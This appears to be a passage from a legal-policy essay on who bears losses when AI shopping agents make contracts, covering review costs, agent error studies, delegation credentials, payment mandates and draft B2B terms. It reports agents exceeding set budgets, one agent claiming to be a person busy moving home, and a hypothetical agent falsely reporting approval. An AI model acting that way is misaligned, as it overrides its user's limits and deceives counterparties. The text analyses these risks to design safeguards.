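The same calculation works for oversight. Suppose an error costs $250 and occurs in 1 percent of purchases, and a review takes $2 worth of the user's time and catches 90 percent of errors. Errors cost an average of $2.50 per purchase, and a review prevents $2.25 of that. If Dana bears the full cost of errors, reviewing each purchase saves an average of 25 cents.

If Dana can cancel half of the bad deals afterwards, the review saves only about $1.13, less than the $2 it costs. In this example, checking pays only if Dana bears at least 89 percent of the losses. Strict attribution, which makes the user answer for whatever the program agrees to, keeps Dana's share above that level. Even a limited right to cancel would reduce it below 89 percent.

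The gain also disappears if reviewers stop paying attention. A review that catches fewer than 80 percent of errors is not worth $2 here, and people who approve purchases by reflex will probably catch fewer than that.

This calculation counts only Dana's money. When Dana overpays by $250, Lee receives the $250, so a review that stops the overpayment protects Dana but doesn't increase their combined wealth. Other errors are wasteful, such as when the program buys a lens that doesn't fit Dana's camera, or when Lee turns away another buyer and then has to start again. The public case for requiring users to check depends mainly on these wasteful errors.

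### How often AI agents get it wrong

Error rates have varied widely between models. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models by having them bargain with each other over real cars, electronics and homes. The buyer's model was given a budget and told to reject any deal above it. Depending on the model, between 0.36 and 11.76 percent of cases still ended over budget.

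The table puts those rates into the review example, with errors still costing $250.

| Share of purchases with an error | A review saves, if Dana bears every error | A review saves, if Dana can cancel half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 percent (the most reliable model in Zhu and colleagues) | $0.81 | $0.41 |
| 1 percent | $2.25 | $1.13 |
| 11.76 percent (the least reliable) | $26.46 | $13.23 |

Under either rule, a $2 review is well worth the cost with the least reliable model and not worth it with the most reliable. The legal rule changes behavior only for models of intermediate reliability, so strict attribution will do less to encourage review as programs improve.

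The real rates for ordinary shopping may be lower. Some budgets in the experiment were below the seller's cost, to test whether the models would walk away, and no model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. All nine models are also now out of date.

The models also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the loosest budgets than with the tightest. Some buyers' models revealed a high budget when asked and then accepted a price above retail. So Dana can't solve the problem by setting a $1,500 limit and hoping the program pays less.

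The quality of the other side's model also matters. Compared with deals between two strong models, buyers using weak models paid up to about 2 percent more, and sellers using weak models received up to 14 percent less. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites further studies that found buying biases that vary by model.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI agents trade real belongings for 69 employees in an office marketplace. Anthropic gave each agent $100 to spend. After a short interview with each employee, the agents wrote listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No human approved any of the deals, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

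Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the mean price was about $20. The people with Haiku didn't notice, and rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for the people with Opus.

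One program in the experiment wrote that it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a person chatting online. Nobody had asked it to hide anything, which shows that a program can pose as human without anyone weighing *g* against *p*. If the program had told Lee that story to get a discount, Dana could have lost the deal because of it.

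### Whether the user should bear every error

Strict attribution gives users a reason to check, but only some of them can check well.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin support this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Kolt quotes them as saying that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Otherwise Dana could escape responsibility for a purchase by sending software instead of a friend.

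Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that if liability depends on how much control a person has over a program, people can reduce their liability by controlling it less. Dana could turn off every approval screen and then argue that the program had acted alone. Strict attribution removes that incentive. It also protects Lee, who could not have prevented the error and did not know a program was involved.

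However, Ayres and Balkin's principle supports equal treatment, not strict liability. It concerns duties of care, and someone who owes a duty of care is not liable for every loss. A careful principal whose human friend ignored a $900 limit would sometimes not be bound by the contract, and could otherwise try to recover the excess from the friend. Treating Dana the same way would leave room for a defense, or at least for a claim against someone able to pay.

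The main objection to strict attribution is that users know too little. Kolt points out that people outside the leading AI companies have limited information about how models work and perform in safety tests. Dana could not have inspected the model for a tendency to overspend. *Project Deal* suggests that experience may not teach users much either, since people with the weaker model were as content as those with the stronger one. Users' instructions also did little to help, since telling a program to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its prices, while the choice of model did.

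Providers can often prevent the same error more cheaply. Suppose a provider spends $100,000 to build a spending limit that the model can't override. If its users make a million purchases a month, the limit costs 10 cents per purchase in the first month and almost nothing after that. If users reviewed every purchase themselves, they would spend $2 million worth of time each month.

Kolt also doubts that human monitoring can work. Constant checking defeats the purpose of delegating, and Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on how odd it is to have people monitor systems that are supposed to outperform them. The hypothetical company that made 12,000 purchases in a weekend would need 800 hours to review them at four minutes each.

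Checking a random sample of contracts costs less than checking them all. If a bad setting had affected one contract in ten, a random check of 50 would find at least one affected contract more than 99 percent of the time. But the company would already have made those contracts. As Kolt observes, monitoring identifies problems and does not prevent them. Another program could check each deal in advance, but it might have the same weaknesses as the agent, and users who trusted it might stop checking deals themselves.

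Kolt would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. When an agent ignores a spending limit, the provider usually meets both criteria. Lee could still collect from Dana instead of having to pursue the provider, and Dana could then recover the excess from the provider.

This arrangement would protect Lee and give the provider a reason to build the limit. It works badly at present because Dana must prove that the provider owed a duty, and liability caps reduce what Dana can recover on large claims. A rule that made providers pay when their software broke a clear limit, whatever their terms said, would improve the provider's incentive more than stricter liability for users would. Dana might then check less, but a working limit would make much of that checking unnecessary.

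### What the program can state about itself

The simplest protection is a sentence at the start of the chat, such as "I'm an AI assistant shopping for Dana, and Dana approves the final price." Lee then knows that a program is writing, who the buyer is, and that "Deal" is not yet final. The sentence leaves out the $900 limit, so Lee can't simply ask for $900.

In a dispute, the chat would show what Lee knew. Lee could no longer claim to have mistaken the program for a person, and would struggle to argue that the program could close at $1,150 without Dana.

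But any program, even one with no connection to Dana, can produce such a sentence, so the sentence doesn't prove that Dana authorized anything. Dana's program might also contradict it later by writing "Dana approved" when Dana had not. And if Lee uses a program too, the notice may reach Lee's software without Lee seeing it.

### Limits that the software can't override

Dana's $900 limit was only text that the model could ignore. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn against giving card details to a program and only telling it to follow a budget, because the model may act unexpectedly or an attacker may manipulate it. They prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces the limit itself.

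A card that declines anything above $900 gives Dana good evidence of what Dana allowed. But it doesn't stop the program from writing "Deal" at $1,150, and if the card was then declined, Lee could sue Dana. A limit of $900 per purchase might also fail if the program split the price into two payments.

A better limit applies before the message is sent. Tannenbaum's sales agent had a filter that compared any price, discount or policy statement with the store's own data before the customer saw it. A buyer's version could hold back any acceptance above $900, but it would have to recognize an acceptance in ordinary language, such as "OK, that works, I'll come by at six", which contains neither a price nor the word "deal".

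### Signed proof of delegation

Lee can't see a filter on Dana's side. South and colleagues propose a digital credential that the program could show instead. The user's account issues it with a cryptographic signature, a code that anyone can check and that no longer matches if someone changes the contents. A counterparty could use it to verify three things:

1. The other party is an AI agent.
2. It acts for a specific human user.
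3. The user has given it permission for the action in question.

The proposal by South and colleagues builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or sign in to one website with an account from another. It would add information about the AI agent and turn the user's plain-language instructions into permissions that a computer can enforce.

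In a dispute, the credential would nearly settle who the principal was. It would also help show what the program was authorized to do, because the permission comes from Dana and not just from the program's statements. If the credential covered purchases up to $900, Lee could not reasonably believe that the program was authorized to pay $1,150. If it covered purchases up to $1,200, Dana would find it very hard to deny the deal.

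But a credential that shows the limit harms the user in bargaining. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers raised their prices to match budgets that buyers' programs had revealed. A safer design would tell Lee only whether the final price is within the limit. Lee could still find the limit by testing several prices, unless the system allowed only one check, after both sides had settled on terms.

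The credential also proves less than it seems to if someone has taken over Dana's account or the software translated Dana's instruction badly. The phrase "ideally around $900", for example, has no obvious equivalent in a permission file. Lee also needs software that can read the credential, which a private seller on a chat site may not have.

### Payment mandates and identification protocols

Payment companies have built narrower versions of the same idea. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A user who is present signs the finished cart, including the item and price. A user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a time, and the AI agent may then complete a purchase that meets them.

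A signed cart at $1,150 would end Dana's argument about authority. Conditions signed in advance would settle less, because a court may still have to decide whether "a lens in good condition" covers one with a small scratch. The larger gap is that mandates work at checkout, and Lee's dispute began in a chat before anyone reached that stage. Mandates would help most if the marketplace told its users that no sale was final until the buyer had signed the cart, so that "Deal" in the chat would be only a step toward a contract.

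Identification protocols instead help a website determine what kind of visitor it has. Sites have long tried to block bots by the names that programs report, but a program can report the name of an ordinary browser, as Amazon accused Perplexity's software of doing. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, a shopping program signs its requests so that a store can check that they come from an approved AI agent.

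Such a signature is good evidence that the store knew it was dealing with software, and it would defeat a later claim that the buyer had concealed the AI. A missing signature proves little, because neither people nor programs designed to pass for people sign their requests. The store's computers can read the signature, but a clerk or private seller reading the chat doesn't see it.

### Confirmation above a threshold

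If a review costs $2 whatever the price, users should reserve it for expensive purchases. If an error costs a quarter of the price, and the error rate is still 1 percent and the detection rate 90 percent, a review saves an average of 0.225 percent of the price. It therefore pays for itself on purchases above about $890. On a $200 purchase, close to the average for Meta's Muse, it would save only 45 cents.

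A threshold near $900 would have stopped Dana's program before it accepted Lee's price. The program could have written, "Let me check and get back to you," without hurting the negotiation much. If Dana had then tapped "approve", the record would show that the program had actual authority.

If the program writes "Deal" before asking Dana to confirm, Lee may already have a contract. Confirmation also fails if the program misreads a clause and leaves it out of the summary it shows the user, who then approves something different from what the seller proposed. Dana would probably still owe the price on the screen, but would have a better argument against being bound by the missing clause.

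### Logs

Logs are useful after something has gone wrong. Kolt notes that AI agents can automatically log their activity in detail, which few human agents do. A complete log would include Dana's instruction, every message to Lee, the listings the program read, and the time the app notified Dana of the price. Those facts bear on authority, mistake, and whether Dana later accepted the deal.

A log is weaker evidence of why the program did something. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, but Kolt cites research suggesting that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. If the log contains the line "the user would probably accept $1,150 for a rare lens", a court should treat it as a clue to why the error happened, not as proof.

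The provider also holds the log, and may be the company Dana wants to blame. It may delete old records or release only some of them, and Lee will probably need a court order to see any. Dana should therefore save a copy of the chat on the first evening. A time stamp and signature from an independent service would make later changes easier to detect, but could not supply what the provider never recorded.

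### Contract terms for businesses

Businesses that trade with each other regularly can settle many of these questions before any program sends a message. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are preparing standard terms for such businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated May 28, which the institute has not yet approved. Two businesses could put the terms into a framework agreement, or a marketplace could include them in the terms its users accept.

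By default, the draft makes each party bear the legal effects of its own system's actions. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", for which the draft gives three possible definitions. Suppose a camera shop sets its program to pay a wholesaler no more than $900 for a lens, and the program agrees to $1,150.

| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Does the $1,150 purchase qualify? |
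|---|---|
| falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Only if the contract itself contains the $900 limit |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the system and its agreed purposes | Probably not, if $1,150 is an ordinary price |
| deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Yes, even if the wholesaler could not see the setting |

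The definition based on the user's settings is the most generous to the shop and the riskiest for the wholesaler, who could lose a sale because of a limit it never saw. Using the limits stated in the contract is fairer because both sides can read them and program their systems to match, as a term in the draft requires.

The parties must also decide what happens after an unexpected outcome. One version releases the shop automatically. Another frees the shop only if it objects promptly and the wholesaler agrees, so it gives the shop little protection against an unwilling wholesaler. A third lets the shop reject the deal by giving prompt notice, and binds the shop if it doesn't.

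The last version creates the best incentives. The shop can get out of a deal caused by a real malfunction, but only if somebody reads the notices, and the wholesaler can treat silence as consent. The shop still has a short time to see whether the market price moves, so the parties should replace "promptly" with a number of hours.

Under the draft, the parties agree in advance that either may use an "eligible" system, which they can define by name, by technical or functional requirements, or broadly enough to include any suitable system. Each therefore knows that software may be writing, though the draft has no separate duty to disclose an AI in each conversation. Under one option, a party that uses an ineligible system bears the effects of everything the system does, must compensate the other side for losses, and can lose the exception for unexpected outcomes. Between businesses, these consequences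 provide some of the deterrence of a fine without requiring a regulator.

In a dispute, the signed agreement would settle most of the questions that Dana and Lee would otherwise have to take to a judge. But it binds only those who accepted it, and it can't override mandatory law on whether a contract is valid. A marketplace could use similar terms for private buyers and sellers, but the draft covers only businesses for now. According to the draft, versions for consumers would need changes, partly because European law restricts unfair terms in consumer contracts.
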